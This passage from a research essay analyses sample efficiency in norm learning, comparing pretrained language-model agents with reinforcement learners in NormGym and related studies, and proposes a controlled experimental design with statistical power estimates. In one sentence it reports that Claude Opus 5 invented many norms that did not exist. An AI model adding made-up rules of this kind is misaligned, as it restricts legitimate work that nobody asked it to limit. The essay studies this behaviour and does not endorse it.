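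Turning an environment into text can also make the task easier. Hu and colleagues converted a grid world into sentences such as "You are two steps from a wall." They limited the goals to picking up objects, because language models struggled even to navigate the grid world. In *Improving the Data-efficiency of Reinforcement Learning by Warm-starting with LLM*, Duong, Yang and Zhang (2025) had language models play simple control tasks from written descriptions. The models did very well at Pendulum, in which the player swings a pendulum up and balances it. The researchers suspect that extra information in their description helped.

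Differences in input can favour either kind of agent. The networks in NormGym had advantages such as knowing the exact distance to the goal. Li and colleagues did not give both kinds of agent the same information, so the size of the effect of these differences is unknown.

Comparisons are also harder to interpret when the agents choose different kinds of actions. A language-model planner often chooses among high-level actions such as "clean room 4", while a network trained from scratch may control the motors directly. In an eight-hour shift with twenty rooms, the planner makes about twenty decisions, and a network that issues ten motor commands per second makes 288,000. If someone complains at the end of the shift that the robot interrupted a meeting, either agent would receive one norm sample, but the network would have far more actions to search for the mistake.

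### Only one agent knows there is a norm

The language models in NormGym had help that the Q-networks did not. Their prompt mentioned that a social norm might apply, and instructed them to consider several possible actions at each step and check whether each would violate a norm.

Telling an ideal learner that a norm applies would save it fairly few examples. If the learner starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that some norm applies, telling it that one does makes every candidate norm ten times as likely. By the Occam bound, this saves ln(10)/ε examples, or about 23 at an error tolerance of ε = 0.1.

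Real models may benefit more from being told that a norm exists. In NormAct, naming only the norm's broad category raised joint success from 20.3% to 34.5%. NormGym's cue is less specific and announces only that there is a norm, so it would probably have a smaller effect. The announcement can also mislead a model into looking for rules everywhere, which may be one reason Opus 5 invented so many.

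### Learning the task and the norm together

An agent trained from scratch needs practice to learn the task, and that practice may count towards the total number of examples even when it contains no information about the norm. In *ZeroHero* (2026), small language agents trained from scratch first learned to imitate an expert and then practised by reinforcement learning. In the game Crafter, an agent needed between four and six million steps of practice before its average exceeded the expert's reference score, even though there was no norm to learn.

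Much of the gap in new layouts between Opus 5 and the NormGym networks trained without penalties comes from navigation. These networks could do the task in the café, but in new layouts their task success was only 23.7% and 34.3%. Joint success can't be higher than task success, so they could not have matched Opus 5's 51.3% joint success in new layouts even if they had never violated a norm.

Some pretrained agents also need many demonstrations to learn the task itself. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *FINE*, trained navigation policies based on vision-language models to follow written directions through unfamiliar buildings. One policy reached its goal in 58.2% of trials after training on all the demonstrations, 38.5% after training on 70% of them, and 9.2% after training on 30%. If such an agent also had to learn a norm, counting all its demonstrations would make the norm look much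 harder to learn than it was.

### Slow learners or poor set-ups?

A comparison favours whichever agent its designers set up better. Li and colleagues used one set of training settings for all fifty norms, and their fully connected network had just two hidden layers of 64 units. They rightly did not adjust the settings in response to the final tests, but a better-tuned or more advanced algorithm might have done considerably better.

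But tuning doesn't necessarily remove the advantage of pretraining. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) compares reinforcement learners with and without pretraining on an expert's behaviour, all tuned by an automated search. In two simulated robot tasks, the learner without pretraining still failed to reach the target score within a million steps. The pretraining data came from an expert on the same task and included no language.

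The language-model agent may be the one that is poorly set up. Hu and colleagues say that language-model agents often learn inefficiently in new environments. They tested GPT-4o in ten small grid worlds, each with four rooms and four objects. The agent had to fetch a randomly chosen object 16 times, always from the same starting position, so it could gradually learn where everything was.

Their method, ECHO, changes only what the agent remembers. After each attempt, the model lists other goals it could have reached along the way and writes directions for them. If it fails to pick up a grey key but passes a grey star, it stores a route to the star. This raised average reward by 80% compared with an agent that simply reasoned and acted. The agent reached the goal with 34 of the 40 stored routes that were checked. Another method, in which the model wrote general advice to itself after each attempt,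 did not help in the grid worlds, but it was the most accurate in a simulated office, where the agent had to find out which colleagues had the information it needed.

GPT-4o is an old model, but set-ups still matter greatly for newer ones. NVIDIA (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30% on ARC-AGI-3 when working alone and 100% as part of a larger agent system. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one test set-up and 99.9% with another, according to EconoTimes (2026). OpenAI's changes to GPT-5.6 Sol's memory had a similar effect. ARC-AGI-3 does not test norms, but a better set-up might also raise Opus 5's and GPT-5.6 Sol's scores in NormGym.

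### Size and pretraining vary together

The layers that Li and colleagues describe add up to about 41,000 parameters for the fully connected network and 1.4 million for the convolutional one. Even the small language models in the same test have about eight billion or more. A comparison between them can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of size.

*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) isolates the effect of pretraining by training the same model, Qwen3-1.7B, from its pretrained weights and from random ones. Both versions predicted what would happen next in the board game Diplomacy and on Polymarket, a prediction market. On Polymarket, the randomly initialised version needed 16 times as many examples to reach about the same accuracy, 320,000 compared with 20,000.

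In Diplomacy, the result depended on the measure. After 20,000 examples, the pretrained model scored 43.9% at predicting how alternative orders would change the board, and the model without pretraining scored 22.1%. After 320,000 examples, the gap had almost closed, with scores of 47.1% and 44.1%. But on another measure, the gap widened with more data in situations where the players' actions interacted strongly. The study tested prediction, and a model that predicts other people's behaviour well may not follow their norms.

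### Changing only the pretraining

Tian and colleagues studied a case closer to the robots in the previous section. Their delivery robot, which has wheeled legs and four cameras, learned from 2,000 clips, or about 17 hours, of people driving it. Before that, most versions of its model were trained to caption web videos, predict how the scene would change, or both, using up to 10,000 hours of video filmed by people as they walked or cycled. All versions had the same architecture.

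The navigation score combines six measures:

score = collision score × walkable-area score × weighted average of progress, time to collision, clearance and instruction compliance.

| Video pretraining | Robot clips | Navigation score | Final position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 0.823 | 0.062 |
| Captions, 10,000 hours | 2,000 | 0.843 | 0.058 |
| Scene prediction, 10,000 hours | 2,000 | 0.866 | 0.055 |
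| Both, 1,000 hours | 2,000 | 0.845 | 0.058 |
| Both, 3,000 hours | 2,000 | 0.862 | 0.056 |
| Both, 10,000 hours | 2,000 | 0.884 | 0.052 |
| Both, 10,000 hours | 1,000 | 0.856 | 0.059 |
| Both, 10,000 hours | 500 | 0.829 | 0.068 |

With the same robot data, each kind of pretraining raised the score, and using both raised it most. With both, 500 clips gave a slightly higher score than 2,000 clips without video pretraining, but a less accurate predicted path. With 1,000 clips, the model with both kinds of pretraining beat the 2,000-clip model on both measures. So a quarter as many clips were enough to match the score, but matching both measures takes between a quarter and half as many.

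Using 1,500 fewer clips saves about 13 hours of driving for each robot or location that needs its own driving data. If an hour of video counts as much as an hour of driving, these savings make up for the 10,000 hours of video after about 780 robots or locations. If an hour of supervised driving counts as much as 100 hours of video, they do so after eight.

The navigation score measures general navigation quality, so it can't show how quickly the robot learned any one norm. The walkable-area score is the part most like a norm. It is 0 if the robot crosses a kerb, or the line between road and pavement, outside a crossing when the human driver did not, and 1 otherwise. Full pretraining raised its average from 0.970 to 0.979, so violations fell from 3.0% to 2.1% of cases. Instruction compliance improved more, from 0.878 to 0.921. Each test covered only one second of movement, among recorded pedestrians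 who could not react to the robot.

Even the version without video pretraining was apparently not trained from scratch, because part of it starts as Qwen3-VL-2B, a pretrained vision-language model. The experiment therefore measures what video pretraining adds to a language model, not the value of the language model itself.

Wan and colleagues tested pretraining without a language model. Their model has to find its way to a destination shown in a photograph. Pretraining on navigation recordings and gameplay videos cut the data it needed in a new environment by a factor of about eight. Before any training there, the pretrained model did better than one without pretraining that had received an eighth of the data.

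Another experiment compared image encoders that had the same architecture but started with either random or pretrained weights. After fine-tuning, the pretrained encoder raised the success rate from 61.3% to 86.7% in one game environment and from 86.0% to 96.7% in another. That encoder had learned only to fill in missing parts of images, so it had no knowledge of norms. Some of a vision-language model's advantage on norms may likewise come from recognising people and doors more reliably.

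### Language models as a warm start

A language model can also help a reinforcement learner only at the start of training. Duong and colleagues had Qwen-7B, a small language model, play the first ten episodes of six simple games and control tasks. A small reinforcement learner trained on recordings of these episodes for 1,000 steps, then continued by trial and error. In the four tasks where it learned the best policy, it needed between a tenth and a half as much data as a learner without this warm start.

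Qwen-7B's own play was often far from optimal, but it was better training data than random play or the first attempts of an ordinary reinforcement learner. The researchers found no clear link between the language model's size and its performance, although a model with half a billion parameters was not useful. They deliberately kept the reinforcement learner small because a large network would have needed a lot of training data. The comparison does not include Qwen-7B's pretraining data.

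None of these tasks involves a norm, but a warm start would complicate a comparison of norm learning. The finished agent is a small network that runs without a language model, so it could easily be mistaken for an agent trained from scratch. A warm start may also teach the task better than the norm. If the language model never enters an occupied room during its ten episodes, the recordings contain no violations or penalties. The network's Q-value for entering such a room is then a guess, and the robot may still have to intrude a few times to correct it.

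### How a metric can reverse a ranking

In the Infocom games, GPT-5 without hints did more than five times as much harm per episode as the 2021 baseline agent. It did about half as much harm per percentage point of progress (0.46 points compared with 0.85) and about the same amount per step. The figures come from separate studies that measured progress differently, so the exact ratios mean little, but which agent ranks as more harmful depends on the unit used.

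Dividing harm by progress favours an agent that gets further, even if much of its harm was unnecessary. Counting harm per episode favours an agent that gets stuck or finishes quickly. In *Latent Action Pretraining Through World Modeling* (2025), pretraining reduced the average number of steps a simulated robot needed to complete its tasks from 102 to 81. If a robot violated a norm at the same rate per step before and after such a change, its violations per episode would fall by about a fifth, even though it had learned nothing about the norm.

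Navigation studies often use a measure that penalises detours. Wan and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both report success weighted by path length:

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ dᵢ / pᵢ,

where Sᵢ is 1 if the robot reaches its goal in trial i and 0 otherwise, dᵢ is the length of the shortest path, and pᵢ is the length of the path the robot took. Suppose that the shortest path is 20 metres and leads through an occupied room, while the way around is 25 metres. A cleaning robot that intrudes scores 1, and one that takes the detour scores 0.8. An agent that ignores the norm will therefore come out ahead unless the compliant agent reaches its goal considerably more often.

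Reward curves can make inaction look like learning. In NormGym, the Q-networks' total reward per training episode started far below zero and rose steeply. Over the last 20,000 training steps, it averaged −25.4 for the fully connected network and −20.8 for the convolutional network. An agent that waited through all 200 steps of an episode without a collision or violation would have scored −20, which is higher than both averages.

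## How would a fair comparison be designed?

An experiment can avoid most of these problems by changing one thing at a time. One suitable design tests each of five agents on all three kinds of norm, after the same numbers of norm samples. Nobody has run such an experiment in full, but several published studies contain parts of it.

### Three norms that differ only in familiarity

Suppose the cleaning robot has to cross the building to reach a spill. Half the rooms on its way are occupied and half have even numbers, with no connection between the two. One of three norms applies:

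- Familiar: do not enter a room while someone is inside.
- Reversed: do not enter a room while it is empty.
- Arbitrary: do not enter a room with an even number.

Each norm forbids half the rooms. A permitted route always exists, but the shortest route breaks the norm. The environment must be designed so that people don't slow the robot down. Otherwise, the robot would learn to avoid occupied rooms from the task alone.

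An agent trained from scratch should need the same number of samples to learn each of these norms if its input shows occupancy and room numbers equally clearly. If it needs 200 samples for the familiar norm and 400 for the reversed one, something in the environment makes the familiar norm easier to learn, and the designers should correct that before they interpret the language model's results.

*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) points out that when a model improves on a familiar task, we can't tell whether it is learning or recalling. The reversed norm lets us tell them apart because they lead to opposite behaviour. A model that only recalls will keep out of occupied rooms however many samples it receives, so it will follow the familiar norm and keep breaking the reversed one. The arbitrary norm is less informative on its own because a model that fails on it may just learn slowly.

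| Agent | Samples for familiar norm | Samples for arbitrary norm | Samples for reversed norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls but does not learn | None | Never meets the target | Never meets the target |
| Recalls and learns | None | Some | More |
| Learns without a prior | Some | About the same | About the same |

A good learner should not need far more examples to learn the reversed norm. By the Occam bound with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, lowering a norm's prior weight from 1/2 to 1/1000 raises the sufficient number of labelled cases from 37 to only 100. A model that needs thousands either started with a prior weight near zero on the reversed norm or uses the evidence poorly.

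Researchers have tested similar reversals in text classification by showing a language model examples with swapped labels, such as film reviews with praise marked as negative, and checking whether it adopts the swap. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), larger models were better at this, and GPT-3 only reached the level of random guessing. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B eight swapped examples, and about 52% of its answers on sentiment then followed the swap. Its accuracy on the true labels fell by 5 to 10 points after one example and by more than 40 after eight, so its answers were still changing when the examples ran out. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that even models with little more than a billion parameters learned swapped labels on some tasks. A test that uses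 only one small number of examples could therefore mistake a model that learns slowly for one that only recalls its training.

The type of fine-tuning also matters. According to *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), training models to follow instructions weakened their ability to adopt swapped labels. Further training with arbitrary labels restored that ability, even though that training included no swapped labels.

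Reversals can be hard even when the agent learned the original rule only recently. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), the rules of an environment change partway through. In 17.7% of episodes, agents noticed that new factors had replaced old ones but missed that another factor's effect had reversed. In 4.1%, they noticed the reversal but missed the replacement.

Researchers have already tested both kinds of agent in Mars, an environment whose worlds contradict common sense. Mars alters the terrain, the conditions for survival and the materials needed to build things (*WALL-E 2.0*, 2025). In *Mars* (2024), reinforcement learners trained for a million steps in each world, whereas the language-model agent in *WALL-E 2.0* had five learning episodes. The rules in Mars determine which actions work but don't forbid any, so a version that tests norm learning would need to add sanctions and give both kinds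 of agent equal training budgets.

### Five agents and two references

A fair comparison would test five agents. Two are versions of the same language model, one prompted and one fine-tuned on the norm samples. The third has the same architecture but starts from random weights. The last two are small reinforcement learners with well-tuned settings, one of which has already mastered the task without any norm. For reference, the comparison would also include agents that are given the norm from the start and agents that receive no norm samples and are not told that a norm exists.

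| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Prompted and fine-tuned language model | Whether samples help more in the context or in the weights |
| Fine-tuned model and its random-weight copy | Everything that pretraining provides, at equal size |
| Random-weight copy and small tuned learner | The effect of architecture and training method |
| Small learner with and without task practice | The cost of learning the task and the norm together |
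| An agent with samples and the same agent told the norm | The difficulty of inferring the norm |
| An agent with samples and the same agent kept blind to the norm | What the samples add to ordinary caution |

The most important comparison is between pretrained and random weights, and robotics researchers have already made it for task success. Lin, Huang and colleagues (*Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization*, 2026) trained a robot policy built on Qwen3-VL-4B from pretrained weights and from random ones, with the same camera image, instructions and training recipe. Random weights lowered success from 92.4% to 66.6% on long tabletop tasks, from 45.8% to 19.4% on tasks modelled on a real robot arm, and from 49.5% to 20.3% for a simulated humanoid. With a larger network for producing the movements, the gap shrank from 26–29 points to 22–23, so the measured benefit of pretraining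 depends partly on the rest of the policy. They used the full training data each time, so the results don't show how many demonstrations pretraining saved.

In *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023) measured how quickly agents learned to follow instructions such as "pick up the key" in a grid world described in text. Flan-T5, a pretrained model with 780 million parameters, reached 80% success after 250,000 steps. A copy without pretraining was still below 20% after 1.5 million steps, as was a learner with about a million parameters. Pretraining therefore reduced the number of steps needed to reach 80% success by a factor of more than six.

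Some of this advantage may not come from knowing the rules of a task. *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) found that language pretraining made a model learn three to six times faster on tasks unrelated to language. *Pre-Trained Language Models for Interactive Decision-Making* (2022) likewise found that pretrained weights helped when the input was not natural language. This is another reason to use three kinds of norm. The model is a better learner in general if pretraining saves nine-tenths of the samples for all three, but the advantage comes from recall if the saving appears only for the familiar norm.

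The random-weight copy may fail to learn anything. In *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025), reinforcement learning on a language model with random initial weights failed to raise the reward in any of four runs, and the model ended up producing nonsense. Starting with behaviour cloning is safer. A planner like the one in NormGym can generate as many demonstrations of the task as needed, and the pretrained and random-weight versions should both train on the same ones.

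To create the reference that knows the norm, the designers state the norm in the language model's prompt and remove forbidden moves from a network's options. They should do this for every norm, because a model may disobey a reversed norm even after reading it. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests whether models follow instructions that go against their training, such as writing code without comments or deliberately giving a wrong answer. The models in LUDIUS nearly always obeyed reversed house rules, but the smaller models in this design might not.

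The two references also give a scale for the scores in between:

share learned = (J − J_blind) / (J_told − J_blind),

where J is joint success. For GPT-5.6 Sol in NormGym, J was 44.0% and J_told was 90.7%. If it would have scored 0% without samples or notice, it learned 49% of what there was to gain. If caution alone would have given it 10%, it learned 42%.

### What should be the same for every agent?

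All agents should receive the same facts about their surroundings, remember the same number of steps and choose from the same moves. The format of the facts is harder to equalise. Carta and colleagues tested a reinforcement learner that received symbols instead of sentences, and it succeeded almost 40% of the time, about twice as often as the learners without pretraining that read text. Using only text would handicap agents trained from scratch, so the designers should test these agents with text and with symbols, and report both results.

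Every agent should receive the same notice that a norm may exist. The language model can read this in a sentence, while a network trained from scratch can receive an extra input that is 1 whenever a norm is in force, although it has to learn what that input means. Each agent should also get the same number of attempts at tuning its settings, using norms that do not appear in the final test.

A norm sample is one move labelled as permitted or as a violation. The designers test each agent after 0, 1, 3, 10, 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 samples, with learning switched off. Half the tests take place in layouts the agent has not seen. In one version, all agents learn from the same recorded moves, which shows how well they use given evidence. In another, they collect their own evidence by acting, and the designers count their violations. The networks in NormGym mostly stood still, so they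 might do much better with recorded moves.

The results should include computing time as well as joint success and violations while learning, because an agent can make up for having few samples by using a lot of computation. For example, each of Li and colleagues' fine-tuning runs took two to four days on four graphics processors.

### How certain are the published scores?

Claude Opus 5's 55.3% in NormGym corresponds to 83 successful episodes out of 150. If the episodes were independent, the 95% interval for a success rate p over n episodes would be

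p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n),

or 55.3% ± 8.0 points. But the three episodes for each norm all relied on the same belief, and if that belief was wrong, the model probably failed all three. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for test items that come in groups. For groups of m episodes with a correlation of ρ between any two of them, it multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With m = 3 and ρ = 0.5, the variance doubles and the interval widens to ±11.3 points.

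| Agent | Score | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83 of 150 (55.3%) | ±8.0 | ±11.3 | ±13.8 |
| Q-network, convolutional | 19 of 150 (12.7%) | ±5.3 | ±7.5 | ±9.2 |

The value ρ = 0.5 is an assumption, and it may be too low for the network, since all 19 of its successes came from access and allocation norms. But even with ρ = 1, the interval for the 43-point gap between the two agents is only about ±17 points, so the gap is too large to be explained by which norms and episodes the test included.

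Smaller differences need a larger test. Miller's formula for the number of items gives the number of norms N needed to detect a true difference δ between agents A and B:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (ω² + (σ_A² + σ_B²)/K) / δ².

Here K is the number of episodes per norm, ω² is the variance across norms of the gap between the agents' true success rates, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances between episodes with the same norm. The constants set a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

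For two agents that score near 50%, ρ = 0.5 makes σ_A² and σ_B² equal to 0.125. If norms that are hard for one agent also tend to be hard for the other, with a correlation of 0.5, then ω² is 0.125 too. With three episodes per norm, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 164 norms if both agents face the same ones, or about 262 per agent if they face different ones. A comparison on NormGym's fifty norms can reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more, so the 11-point lead of Opus 5 over GPT-5.6 Sol could be due to chance.

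The software library *evalci* (2026) does this kind of calculation and corrects for multiple comparisons, which this design would need. Five agents form ten pairs for each of the three kinds of norm, making thirty comparisons. Even if all the agents were equally good, we would expect one or two comparisons to look significant at the 5% level.

### Why add norms instead of episodes?

More episodes reduce only the chance variation between attempts at the same norm. With unlimited episodes, the terms σ_A² and σ_B² would drop out of the formula, but the experiment would still need 98 norms to detect a 10-point difference.

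Extra learning runs help more. For a network, this means training again from different random weights, and for a prompted language model it means repeating the learning phase. Suppose half of the correlation between episodes comes from the norm and half from the learning run they share. The interval around a score of 55.3% would then be:

| Norms | Learning runs per norm | Episodes per run | Total episodes | 95% interval |
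|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 3 | 150 | ±11.3 |
| 50 | 1 | 6 | 300 | ±10.5 |
| 50 | 3 | 2 | 300 | ±8.9 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 | 300 | ±8.0 |
| 300 | 1 | 1 | 300 | ±5.6 |

Doubling the episodes barely narrows the interval, but spreading the same 300 episodes over 300 norms halves it. The additional norms must be different enough to serve as separate tests. Many of NormGym's queue norms are mirror images, such as a bend to the left and a bend to the right, so a model that gets one right will probably get the other right too.

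The designers can restart the random-weight copy with new weights as often as they like, but the pretrained model comes from a single pretraining run, and repeating the experiment can't remove the effects of chance in that run. To draw conclusions about pretraining in general, they would have to use several pretrained models.

### Does it matter whether the norm or the task comes first?

The small learner with task practice masters its task before it encounters the norm. It might learn differently if the norm came first. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, propose testing the effect of training order on a language model with public weights. In one phase, human judgements determine whether the model earns a reward for completing its task or for respecting a rule of conduct. In the other, only completing the task earns a reward. The experiment would run the phases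 in both orders and vary their lengths. It would also compare supervised learning with reinforcement learning, and training on the whole history with training on only the latest observations.

After the norm phase, researchers would measure how much task-only training it takes to undo the norm. They would also reverse the order and measure how much human feedback it takes to undo the task-only training. Finally, they would raise the task reward above any level used in training to see whether a high enough reward makes the model break the norm.

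Their predictions come from an idealised learner that remembers every case and starts with even odds. After h cases that reward the rule and k cases that reward only the task, it breaks the rule with probability

(k + 1) / (h + k + 2).

Once the agent has seen h cases that reward the rule, it needs more than h task-only cases to start preferring the violation, but its first violation typically comes after about √(2h ln 2) task-only cases. If h is 100, its preference reverses after about 100 task-only cases, while its first violation comes after about 12.

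Brennan and colleagues tried both orders on very small networks, which learned to predict the rewarded action in 144 simulated situations. When about 139 human-judged cases per situation came first, followed by 21 task-only cases, a network that kept training on its whole history had a 12% probability of breaking the rule in situations where people never rewarded the task. For a network that trained only on the latest observation, the probability was above 97% after three or four task-only cases. When 14 task-only cases per situation came first, the network with the full history still had a violation probability of about 10% after the human phase, while the other network forgot the task-only phase almost immediately. Order therefore had little effect on the network that kept its history and a large effect on the one that didn't.

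This experiment would also measure how long a norm lasts. An agent that learns a norm from ten samples and loses it after three contrary cases may be less useful than one that needs 200 samples and keeps it. A prompted language model can lose a norm even faster, since clearing its context erases whatever it learned there. As proposed, the experiment includes only a language model, so it would need the random-weight copy and the small learners to show whether pretraining makes a norm last longer.

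### Which parts are impossible?

Nobody can train a frontier-size model from random weights on robot data alone, because robots have not recorded nearly enough data. Outsiders also can't reset the weights of a closed model. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that even RT-1, a well-known model that learned from robot trajectories, used pretrained image and language encoders. It warns that comparisons must separate a model's starting weights from its later robot data.

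The nearest substitute is an open model with a few billion parameters, like the one Lin and colleagues used, but the result might not apply to larger models. The small language models in NormGym almost never succeeded, so a small pretrained model might do no better on an arbitrary norm than its random-weight copy, even if a frontier model would do much better. The small model would probably also depend more on recall, since the ability to adopt swapped labels grows with size. Repeating the experiment at several sizes would show a trend, but extending that trend to a frontier model would be guesswork.

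A copy with no pretraining at all may also be impractical. Carta and colleagues kept the pretrained word representations in their version without pretraining and gave it a new output layer, because the original way of scoring actions failed with random weights. Their comparison therefore doesn't measure what those representations contributed.

No one can remove a familiar norm from a frontier model's memory to see how the model would learn that norm without already knowing it. A laboratory could, however, pretrain a small model on text after deleting every passage about interrupting people. That would be a more direct test than inventing an arbitrary norm, but a filter would miss indirect evidence, such as a story in which someone knocks and waits.

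The comparison would take a lot of computing, but not a prohibitive amount. With 164 norms of each of the three kinds and one run per norm, the fine-tuned model needs 492 runs. At the speed of Li and colleagues' fine-tuning, all the runs, at 10,000 samples each, would take about three years on one GPU or less than two weeks on a hundred. Writing the norms may be harder, since each of the 164 familiar norms needs a reversal that is just as easy to follow. There is one for "do not enter an occupied room" but not for "return the mop after using it".
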